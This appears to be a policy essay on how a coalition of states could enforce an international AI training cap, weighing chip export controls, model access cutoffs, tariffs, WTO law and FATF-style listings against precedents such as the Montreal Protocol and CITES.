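China is the only country that a broad group of suppliers has spent several years trying to cut off from advanced AI chips. The results are mixed, and both sides of the debate often cite the same facts.

Smugglers have supplied China with some of the AI chips it could not buy legally. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the smuggling. Traders allegedly route chips through third countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

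President Trump also relaxed the controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's powerful H200, making them legal to sell again in return for a 25 percent tariff. Meanwhile, members of Congress were pushing the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that their chips stay in authorized places. Chatham House calls American policy inconsistent and argues that it leaves partners such as Taiwan and the Netherlands unable to plan. A coalition would have a similar problem if its largest member kept changing its policy on sales.

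China also makes its own AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That ceiling is not much above the middle estimate for the number smuggled in 2024, and Huawei's chips were weaker than Nvidia's best. SMIC's revenue grew 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026 alone, but that figure covers all its chips, so it is weak evidence of how many advanced ones it can make.

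Chinese companies can also rent chips that they could not import. The chips stay in a data center in another country and engineers in China use them over the internet, so customs officials have no shipment to stop. To close this route, the coalition would have to make cloud companies verify who their customers are, including customers that use local subsidiaries to hide their identity.

Developers need less computing power if they use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) cites an American official who said Washington considers distillation the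 main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who said it was one factor among several.

Chatham House argues from this record that any single point of control will eventually fail. It thinks the belief behind the controls, that hardware decides who leads in AI, is outdated because better algorithms now let developers get more out of the same chips. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a model competitive with American ones and far cheaper. It also argues that countries gain from AI by using it widely, which doesn't always require the largest models. It would keep export controls but combine them with limits on training compute, restrictions on how people can query models, and checks on who rents cloud computing.

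DeepSeek's success is good evidence that late and leaky controls fail, but much weaker evidence that a developer without chips can keep up, because the company had good chips. CSIS reports that DeepSeek trained one of its 2024 models on Nvidia chips that it had reportedly stockpiled before the October 2022 controls. It trained its R1 model on H800s, a slower version that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

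Defenders of the controls also cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that efficient algorithms make chips more valuable because companies spend the savings on training better models. Amodei has an interest in the controls because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but his argument doesn't depend on that interest. Even Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power.

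The controls have probably slowed China down, but they clearly have not stopped it. The size of their effect is uncertain because nobody can observe how good Chinese AI would be without them. China also had unusual advantages in withstanding the controls, including a chip industry and a market large enough to attract smugglers. Most other countries would have fewer ways to cope, unless China supplied them.

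### What a complete cutoff would achieve

Even if the coalition stopped all new chips from reaching the violator, the violator would keep its old ones and would fall behind only because everyone else kept buying. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table below shows how far a state that starts with 10 percent of the world's computing power would fall behind if the world's total grew at the same rate. The world starts with 100 units, and the last two columns assume that smuggling and domestic factories let the violator's computing power grow 1.5-fold a year.

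| Years after the cutoff | World total | Violator, fully cut off | Its share | Violator with leaks | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 250 | 10 | 4% | 15 | 6% |
| 2 | 625 | 10 | 1.6% | 22.5 | 3.6% |

For a government that wants to lead in AI, falling from 10 percent to 1.6 percent in two years would be a severe penalty. Even with the leaks, it would lose nearly two-thirds of its share. But few governments have 10 percent to lose. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures showing that the United States and China together control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A third country would have to own all the rest to have 10 percent.

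Shares matter less if the coalition aims to prevent a dangerous model. The violator still has all 10 of its original units after two years, and it may not need more. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that most of the company's Claude models from that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. At ideal speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, and a state with a tenth of the world's AI chips would have far more than 100,000.

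The old chips would also become more useful over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about sixfold each year. If the violator kept up with those improvements, its 10 units would do as much after one year as 60 units do with today's algorithms, and as much as 360 after two. Other countries would benefit equally, so the violator would still fall behind them, but its own models would keep getting better.

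The violator would have to divide those chips between training, research experiments and serving its users. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a shortage would leave the violator fewer chips for testing new ideas. It might train one forbidden model and then struggle to run millions of copies of it or develop a successor. The coalition's best hope is that a government would foresee these limits and decide not to train the first model.

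### Switching off the models

A ban on AI models works much faster than a ban on chips, because most people use the best models through a company's servers and the company can switch off their access. The United States showed how this might look in June 2026, although it was not enforcing an international agreement.

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to ensure compliance, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

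Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It said the example it had seen uncovered only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. A senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*) but kept the power to withdraw access again (Axios, 2026, *Trump puts allies on notice*).

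The cutoff was much faster than the equipment controls, which took eleven months. It took only one letter to one company, and no other government had to agree. A cutoff like this also meets the legal requirement that countermeasures be reversible, because the company can restore access. But the order was poorly targeted. A coalition that wanted to deny a model to one country would need companies that could reliably identify that country's users. Otherwise, the coalition would cut off its own citizens too.

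The allies objected. A European Commission spokesman said that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes calls for European self-reliance from politicians as different as Gabriel Attal, a French centrist, and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) urged European states to prioritize reducing their digital dependence.

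Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The European Commission had already proposed a law on June 3 to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years, but had not settled how to pay for its wider technology program. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that acting alone might give the United States more leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend on it less later.

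In the meantime, the allies stayed close to Washington. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration on June 25, while the restrictions were still in force. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to work with the American system where they could and otherwise build around it. Europe would need years to replace American models, so its anger had little immediate effect on its actions.

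These countries were angry in large part because they had broken no rule. They might have accepted a cutoff more readily if a treaty had set out the grounds in advance and they had helped judge the case. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for roughly this when he told Axios that trusted partners should take part in the process, so that countries apply similar standards instead of having them imposed.

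A coalition would also have to worry about Chinese models. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that they reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, although they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon, and that American export controls cannot reach them. Users can download many of them and run them on their own machines, and no government can withdraw a copy that somebody already has. A ban on foreign models would therefore do the most harm to a country that wanted the best models and could not build them, which probably does not describe a country that has just trained a model far above the cap.

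## Can trade restrictions make states join and comply?

A state that can train its own models may not mind losing access to foreign ones, but it probably still sells cars, clothes or machinery abroad, and trade restrictions threaten those sales. Restrictions can also give governments a reason to join an agreement. If members trade freely with each other and restrict trade with everyone else, membership is valuable even to a government that cares little about the agreement's purpose.

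Supporters of this idea usually cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans and to make electronics. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of the five main CFCs by 1998. The parties later changed this to an almost complete phase-out by the end of 1995 and gave developing countries until 2010.

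### The trade ban in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries that have not joined. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes three kinds of restriction.

| Goods | Rule for trade with non-members | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The main CFCs and halons (used in fire extinguishers) | Import ban from January 1990, export ban from January 1993 | Took effect |
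| Products containing them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners | Import ban within a year of May 1992, when a list of products took effect | Took effect, but members drew up no lists for chemicals added later |
| Products made with them but not containing them, such as some electronics | Members had to decide by 1994 whether a ban was feasible | Members decided in 1993 that it was not |

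A country could avoid the bans without joining. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members may trade with a non-member if their meeting finds that the country fully obeys the limits and has supplied the data to prove it.

The treaty also gave exporters a reason to recruit their customers. It limits each member's consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country that made 100 tons and exported 20 to a non-member had previously counted 80 tons as consumption, but now had to count all 100.

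According to the OECD, the Montreal Protocol's trade measures had two aims, to bring every country into the treaty and to stop CFC factories from moving to countries outside it. Brack reports that negotiators later disagreed about which aim mattered more, but the second helped the first. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that outsiders believed the threat of trade restrictions because members had their own reason to impose them. If members kept buying CFCs from outsiders, production would move abroad and undo the members' cuts. In Barrett's view, the threat alone changed behavior, and members never had to carry it out.

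South Korea is probably the best example. It was making more of its own CFCs each year and could probably have supplied all its needs. But in 1989 it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics, and a ban on goods made with CFCs would have threatened its sales to the United States and Europe. It joined in 1992, apparently because of this threat, before anyone had established that customs officers could not enforce such a ban. In 1993, a panel of experts advised that the ban would cost far more than it was worth, because CFCs used to clean electronics leave no detectable trace. UNEP's *Decision V/17* records the members' agreement that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage.

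### When joining becomes the better choice

The OECD describes an "accelerator" in the trade measures. Each country that joins shrinks the market open to outsiders, which gives the next country more reason to join.

In this invented example, a small country's trade in the affected goods is worth 10 units and complying with the treaty costs 4. The country loses its trade with outsiders if it joins and its trade with members if it stays out. The last column adds a payment of 3 units for joining.

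| Share of the market inside the treaty | Net gain from joining | Net gain with the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −8 | −5 |
| 50% | −4 | −1 |
| 60% | −2 | 1 |
| 70% | 0 | 3 |
| 90% | 4 | 7 |

Joining makes sense only once members hold more than 70 percent of the market, or 55 percent with the payment. While members hold less than half the market, the trade ban discourages joining, because a new member would give up more trade than it kept. A small group of enthusiasts therefore cannot rely on a trade ban to attract everyone else. It has to start with large markets, pay others to join, or both.

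The Montreal Protocol combined trade restrictions with payments to developing countries. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990. India was planning to expand its production and use of CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. India and China, with nearly 40 percent of the world's people, said they would join only if they received enough money. In London in 1990, the rich countries agreed to a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. It began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China. By July 2007 contributions had reached $2.27 billion, by Barrett's figures. The OECD thinks the fund was critical to getting those two countries to join, after which the trade restrictions made joining the best choice for practically everyone else.

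The treaty gave developing countries that joined ten extra years to make their cuts. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of the main CFCs and halons nearly doubled in China and almost tripled in India, while it fell by 88 percent in the European Union. An AI agreement could hardly offer a large new member ten years of unrestricted training.

The trade bans also targeted outsiders rather than members that cheated. In 1997 members rejected a proposal to ban trade in the controlled chemicals with any member that failed to set up a required licensing system. They did agree that a member still producing a chemical after its deadline could not export used or recycled supplies of it. This penalty is much weaker than the one for staying out, so the treaty's success is better evidence that trade restrictions can get states to join than that they can make members comply.

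### Did the trade threat do the work?

The rival explanation is that the Montreal Protocol required cuts that the United States, the most important country, already wanted to make. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) reports US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the United States would have gained $1,373 billion (in 1985 dollars) by making the required cuts alone, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. With the whole treaty in force, the benefits rose to $3,575 billion for the same cost. The United States therefore had no reason to cheat, whatever other countries did.

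American companies came to want the treaty too. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, which pushed manufacturers to look for substitutes. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) explains that American companies wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules they did, and that those developing substitutes would gain customers abroad. DeSombre calls it partly a "happy coincidence" that some of the main producers of the old chemicals were also the main inventors of the new ones.

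Statistical studies give the trade account little support. In *Why cooperate?*, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) found little evidence that the behavior of a country's largest trading partners influenced its decision to ratify. They concluded that most countries acted without regard to what others did. This counts against a simple version of the accelerator, though a government might respond to the total size of the market inside the treaty, or to a ban it expects later, without copying its main partners.

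Other evidence for the rival account is weaker than it first seemed. Estimates of CFC emissions in the late 1980s suggested that richer countries had voluntarily made larger cuts before the treaty took effect. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that these estimates were largely filled in by calculation and overstated the cuts compared with what countries reported to the UN.

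Self-interest also explains the start of the process better than the end. American estimates put the loss of ozone by 2100 at 50 percent without any controls, 49 percent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 percent with the treaty. American self-interest and cheap substitutes made the agreement possible, but countries with growing CFC industries still had to join, and the money and the threat of trade restrictions probably brought many of them in.

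An AI cap would start from a worse position than the limits on CFCs did. A country that gave up CFCs on its own still prevented some skin cancer among its people, whereas one that stopped training larger models on its own would reduce one source of danger but might hand the lead to a rival. Larger models also have no obvious substitute, unless developers could get the same benefits from models below the cap.

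### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar approach to greenhouse gases. Club members would each adopt a minimum carbon price, through a tax or by making companies buy permits to emit, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus preferred this to taxing the carbon emitted in making each product. A uniform tariff requires no emissions calculations, and it puts more pressure on non-members, because most of a country's emissions come from things it does not export.

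Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divided the world into 15 regions. Each region joined if it would be better off inside the club, after counting the cost of cutting emissions, the damage from climate change and the effect of the tariffs. He tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide and tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no effective club survived. At $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent was enough to bring in nearly every region. Higher carbon prices required higher tariffs, and at $100 a ton participation was far from complete even with a 10 percent tariff.

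The tariff also reduces the second-order free-rider problem. Foreign sellers often absorb part of a small tariff by cutting their prices, so a large importer can gain by imposing one. Members then have a selfish reason to punish outsiders. But very high tariffs reduce trade so much that they hurt the importer too, so this works only for mild penalties.

Retaliation could cancel the gain. Nordhaus's results assume that outsiders do not retaliate with tariffs, and the proposal includes changing international trade law to forbid them. A great power facing a penalty tariff would probably ignore such a law. Barrett warned in 2008 that harsher trade penalties tend to be less credible, and that using them to enforce an agreement others consider unfair might start a trade war. Developing countries could fairly object to a tariff imposed on them for declining a carbon price set by countries responsible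 for most past emissions. Barrett adds that members who expect real penalties may weaken the rules so that no one is ever penalized.

Governments have so far avoided using a common tariff to penalize countries that stay outside a climate agreement. The Group of Seven rich democracies founded a Climate Club in 2022, but its members do not impose such a tariff.

The European Union's carbon border charge is closer to what Nordhaus rejected. It applies to a few products, including steel, aluminum, cement and fertilizer, and the amount depends on the emissions from making them. Importers can deduct a carbon price already paid in the country of origin, so a foreign government that introduces one can collect money that would otherwise go to Europe.

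The charge began to apply to imports in January 2026, but under rules adopted in 2025, importers do not start buying certificates for that year until February 2027. Most evidence of its effect therefore concerns how governments prepared. In 2025, Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to the EU, passed a law to set up a carbon market, and China extended its own to steel, cement and aluminum. Both had other reasons to act, but the timing fits the South Korean pattern, in which a government adjusts before the restriction hurts it.

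Russia began a WTO complaint against the charge in May 2025. That August, after American objections, the EU promised in a joint statement with the United States to work on more flexibility in how it applied the charge. The charge is modest and covers only a few materials, so a coalition should expect much stronger pressure over a tariff meant to change American AI policy.

### Suspending trade under CITES

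The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) offers better evidence about members that break the rules. Members allow trade in listed animals and plants only with the right permits. If a member persistently fails to control its trade or pass the necessary laws, a committee of member governments can recommend that the other members stop trading listed species with it. The committee has no customs officers, so each government enforces the suspension at its own border by refusing that member's permits.

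Three well-known early targets all changed course, though not equally fast.

| Target | Suspension | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 1985 to 1990 | Left the convention in 1988 and rejoined in 1990 |
| Thailand | 1991 to 1992 | Passed a new wildlife law |
| Italy | 1992 to 1993 | Tightened its controls |

Three prominent successes do not show how often suspensions work in general, and some suspensions have lasted far longer. Somalia, whose government has had little control over much of its territory, was under one for roughly two decades. A penalty works better on a government that can comply but has not bothered to than on one that cannot.

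CITES also has advantages that an AI coalition would lack. Most countries lose very little by refusing another country's reptile skins or orchids, so they have little reason to leave enforcement to others. A suspension is easy to justify because it covers the same trade that the target failed to control. A government can usually satisfy the committee by passing a law or training officials. Complying with the request to pause in the first step of the penalty ladder is similarly easy, but a government would find it much harder to give up a frontier model.

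Even so, the CITES practice of having other states carry out suspensions is worth copying. Barrett contrasts this kind of penalty with the one in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. A country that emitted 100 tons too much had to cut an extra 130 tons in the next period. But it could insist on a generous limit when negotiating that period's targets, or miss its target again. A state that violated an AI agreement and was ordered to reduce its own future training could do the same.

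### What an AI import ban would have to identify

The violator's AI could reach other countries in the same three forms as CFCs. A company could sell access to a forbidden model, sell products that contain it, or export other products made with it.

Customs officials can rarely enforce the first form, because most customers use AI over the internet. Governments could instead forbid their own companies from buying from the violator's developers, and could order app stores, cloud providers and payment companies to stop serving those developers. This would stop most large businesses from using the violator's AI, because they need contracts and support. It would do little to stop people from using a model they had already downloaded.

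States could restrict trade in products that contain an AI model, such as robots and phones, by listing the relevant types of product, as the Montreal Protocol did with refrigerators. But inspection would work less well than it did for CFCs in refrigerators, because a manufacturer could ship a robot with a permitted model and later replace the model with a forbidden one through a software update.

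Goods made with AI would be the hardest to trace. To apply an import ban to a car from the violating state, customs officials would need to know whether someone had used AI to design the car, write its software or run the factory. They would also need to know which model it was and whether its training had broken the cap. Governments would then have to decide how much use counts, since an engineer might have asked the model a single question or let it design the engine.

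The car would show no trace of the model, and many of its parts would come from other countries with their own suppliers. A company could also distill the forbidden model into a smaller one and truthfully report that it used only the smaller one. Trager and colleagues, whose certification plan depends on such a ban, acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. They point to methods for tracking a product through its supply chain and for marking digital files so that others can check their origin. These methods would help honest companies prove that they complied, but they are much less useful when the violating government controls the records and wants its exporters to pass.

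A coalition could presume that all goods from certain industries in the violating state were made with forbidden AI unless the exporter proved otherwise. Few exporters could prove this, so the import ban would in practice cover ordinary goods because of where they came from.

An openly declared tariff on unrelated goods would achieve much the same with less paperwork. Customs officers already record where goods come from, and governments can raise a tariff in steps or remove it when the violator complies. Companies would try to avoid the tariff by sending goods through third countries, but officials have long experience with that kind of fraud.

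A mild tariff might not be enough, though. Suppose the violator sells $500 billion worth of goods a year to the other nineteen states and expects the forbidden model to be worth $100 billion a year. Even if its exporters paid the whole tariff and sold as much as before, the rate would have to reach 20 percent to cancel the gain. In practice, consumers in the other states would pay part of the tariff, while lost sales would add to the violator's losses. A government that thought the model essential to its security might accept any tariff the others were willing to impose. This resembles the $100 carbon price in Nordhaus's model, where complying costs too much for a moderate tariff to enforce the rule. Tariffs are more promising against smaller countries that depend on exports and have less to gain from breaking the cap.

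### What world trade law allows

WTO members promise not to charge one another tariffs above agreed maximums, to treat each other's goods equally, and generally not to ban imports or exports. A penalty tariff on one country would break the promise of equal treatment and probably exceed the agreed maximum. The nineteen would have to justify it under one of the exceptions in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods. A separate agreement with similar exceptions covers services, including AI sold over the internet.

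Article XX of the GATT permits measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in similar conditions or serve as disguised protectionism. In the closest precedent, the United States banned shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles as it required. The WTO's Appellate Body found in 1998 that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. After the United States made the rules more flexible and tried to negotiate with the countries affected, the Appellate Body accepted the ban in 2001. A restriction based on how a foreign government regulates its producers can therefore be lawful.

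That precedent would help justify a ban on the violator's AI models, but would help much less with a tariff on its shirts, which endanger nobody. The nineteen would have to argue that the tariff protects life by pressuring the violator's government, and the violator would answer that this reasoning could justify a tariff on anything.

Article XXI lets a state take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel ruled that panels can check whether an emergency exists, though it accepted Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine. In 2022 panels rejected American security arguments for tariffs on steel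 and aluminum. A secret training run that several governments considered a threat to their survival would be a stronger case for the exception than cheap steel imports, but a modest breach of the cap with no sign of harm might not count as an emergency.

Article XXI also covers measures taken under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security, so a Security Council resolution would settle most of these doubts, but the United States or China could veto a resolution aimed at itself.

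The nineteen might also face the broader charge that such economic pressure is unlawful coercion. Székely (2024), in *Export Restrictions in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Computing*, considers the law unclear. A 1970 UN declaration says that no state may use economic measures to force another to give up its sovereign rights. During the 1973–74 oil embargo, the United States itself interpreted such texts as forbidding economic coercion. A target could cite that position today, although the declaration is not binding and states use economic pressure constantly.

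For a time, WTO members could expect a final ruling on such disputes. Barrett describes how the system worked after the United States put tariffs on steel in 2002. The EU won its case and prepared authorized tariffs on products chosen for their political importance, including citrus fruit from Florida. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

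The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it, as the United States did after losing the 2022 steel cases. China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

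This makes it easier for a coalition to impose a legally doubtful tariff, since the target may never get a final ruling against it. But the coalition would also have no final ruling to show hesitant members that the tariff was lawful, and the target could retaliate without waiting for permission.

The twenty states could avoid some of this trouble by listing the permitted trade penalties in the AI agreement and promising not to challenge them at the WTO. That promise would not bind states outside the agreement, so the twenty could ask the WTO for a waiver covering penalties against those states. Several governments did this in 2003 for a scheme that bans trade in rough diamonds with countries outside it, to keep out stones that finance wars. WTO rules require a three-quarters majority for a waiver, but in practice WTO members decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block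 it.

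## Does exclusion from clubs and loss of reputation change state behaviour?

Chip bans and tariffs cost the states that impose them money. Two milder penalties may cost much less. Other governments may trust the violator less and make fewer agreements with it, or they may exclude it from groups whose members share benefits. Each government decides for itself how much to trust the violator, but the members of a group must agree to exclude it and then keep it out.

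Suppose a government is considering a joint research project with the violator. The government will gain 10 units if the violator keeps its promises and lose 20 if the violator cheats. Before the AI breach, the government thought the violator 90 percent likely to keep its word, so it expected to gain 7 units. If the breach lowers that estimate to 60 percent, the government expects to lose 2 units and will turn the project down, even if it doesn't want to punish anyone. All nineteen governments can reach this conclusion separately. None gives anything up by refusing, so the second-order free-rider problem disappears.

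If the estimate falls only to 80 percent, the project is still worth 4 units. A government that refused it would give up those 4 units to punish the violator, so it would be tempted to leave the punishment to others. Reputation therefore enforces an agreement by itself only when the breach makes other states seriously doubt the violator's next promise.

### One reputation or several

In *How International Law Works* (2008), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman argued that states keep burdensome promises partly because a good record gets them better terms in later agreements. A state with a poor record may have to offer more, accept tighter inspections or go without an agreement. Guzman conceded that reputation is least likely to decide what a state does when the stakes are very high, as they often are in national security.

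Some of the best evidence comes from lending. For *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), the political scientist Michael Tomz studied three centuries of loans to governments. Lenders protected their own money by charging risky borrowers more. New borrowers paid higher interest than those with a record of repayment, and the gap narrowed as the new borrowers repaid. Investors also considered the circumstances, so a government that defaulted during a worldwide depression lost less of their trust than one that defaulted in good times. Tomz found little sign that creditors relied on gunboats or trade sanctions to get paid.

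George Downs and Michael Jones expected much less from reputation in general. In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), they argued that a state has different reputations in different fields. When a government breaks a promise because keeping it has become burdensome, other states have reason to doubt its promises that could become burdensome for the same reason, if it values them no more than the one it broke. They learn little about its other promises. A country that misses an emissions target because its economy grew quickly may still be reliable about extraditing criminals.

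Tomz's findings are compatible with this, since lenders judged borrowers by their earlier loans. It is harder to say how much a bad record in one field damages a state's reputation in others. A secret training run would probably make other governments more suspicious in talks on nuclear, biological or cyber weapons, where a state can also gain a military advantage by cheating. It would hardly affect agreements on air routes or the soybean trade. Other governments might also excuse a violation if a rival outside the agreement had been racing ahead. They might decide that the violator would keep its word in ordinary circumstances, much as lenders were lenient about defaults in a depression.

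### Grey lists and black lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is one of the precedents for the certification plan. Its members decide together which countries have weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing, then leave much of the response to banks and investors.

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, describe how the FATF reaches a judgment. A team of about five experts spends around ten working days in a country, and the members discuss its report at least 27 weeks later. A country with serious weaknesses that agrees to fix them goes on the grey list. One that makes too little progress and doesn't cooperate can go on the black list, which as of October 2026 held only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

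*International cooperation* (2026), by Finland's financial regulator, Finanssivalvonta, explains what the FATF's lists mean for banks. The FATF wants governments to close North Korea's bank branches, limit business with its people and end correspondent relationships, the arrangements through which banks make international payments for one another. For Myanmar it asks only for extra checks. Grey-listing doesn't require extra checks, and the FATF tells banks not to cut off whole classes of customers because of it.

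Banks often reduce their business with listed countries anyway. After the October 2026 changes to the lists, the US Treasury's financial crime unit told American banks to consider the FATF's position in their risk policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Banks have to pay staff to check customers in listed countries, and they can expect trouble from their own regulators if they handle dirty money. If those customers bring in little profit, a bank may prefer to drop them to protect itself. This adds to the pressure on the listed government, even if the bank doesn't intend it.

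The political scientist Julia Morse calls this market enforcement. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she found that listing made countries more likely to adopt laws against terrorist financing that met the FATF's standard. That is good evidence that a list can change legislation, but a government can pass a law without doing much to enforce it. In January 2026, Iran reported that it had ratified two UN conventions, on organized crime and terrorist financing, as the FATF had long demanded. The FATF considered Iran's reservations to them far too broad and kept it on the black list. Iran has not carried out most of the plan it was given in 2016.

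### What a listing costs

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied foreign capital entering emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Because a listing might coincide with a recession or a rise in American interest rates, they used a statistical method to select control variables from 2,842 candidates. In the quarters around a grey-listing, capital inflows were lower by 7.6 percent of GDP (95 percent confidence interval roughly 4.6 to 10.5 percent). Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans all fell. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion, the drop would be $1.9 billion.

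The true effect is probably smaller. Grey-listings were only about 0.7 percent of the observations, and the estimate drops to 4.8 percent if the comparison covers just one quarter on each side of the announcement. With data through 2024, Lagarda and Verastegui estimate a fall of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million for the same country. A second method, which looks only for a sudden break at the date of the formal listing, gives a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. They warn that some money may move to informal channels not captured in the data.

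Other studies had mixed results. Kida and Paetzold report that Morse found a drop of 15 to 16 percent in bank inflows, though only ten of the 39 countries in the sample were on the grey list. A study of payment messages between banks found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments, while the number they sent did not consistently change. An earlier study of 38 tax havens found little effect of any kind.

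A country that leaves the list recovers only 40 to 70 percent of the flows it lost, by Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. This incomplete recovery weakens the incentive to comply. A coalition can lift its own tariffs as soon as a violator deletes a forbidden model, but it cannot order private banks to resume business with that country.

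The losses are also concentrated in emerging economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. Kida and Paetzold left China out of their sample because of its size and other unusual features, so their estimate is a poor guide to how a listing would affect China.

### Russia's suspension from the FATF

On February 24, 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia's membership, the first time it had suspended a member. Dawn's *FATF suspends Russia's membership over Ukraine war* reported that Russia could no longer attend meetings or see documents but still had to meet the FATF's standards and pay its dues.

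Ukraine wanted the FATF to go further and put Russia on the black list, which would have made it harder for Russia to raise and move money. Members discussed the proposal in October 2024. According to a Reuters report cited by AML Intelligence (2024), the countries that rejected it included China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The FATF's president, Elisa de Anda, said in February 2025 that suspension "is different than any process of greylisting or blacklisting" (AML Intelligence, 2025).

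Keeping Russia out of meetings had almost no downside for the other members, whereas blacklisting it would have disrupted trade that several of them wanted to continue. Their objection can also be defended on principle. Banks react to the FATF's lists because they treat a listing as a sign of financial risk. If members listed countries for invading their neighbors, the lists would become a less reliable guide to that risk, and banks might pay less attention to them. An AI coalition that asked the FATF to list a state for breaking a training cap would probably meet the same objection.

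On December 3, 2025, the European Union acted without the FATF and added Russia to its own list of high-risk countries, which requires banks and other businesses in the EU to check dealings with Russia more strictly (Bloomberg Government's *EU Commission Adds Russia to Money Laundering High-Risk List*, 2025). The change took effect on January 29, 2026, according to Prošek's *Russia Added to the EU List of High-Risk Third Countries for AML*. The EU already had extensive economic sanctions on Russia, so it will be hard to tell how much the listing added.

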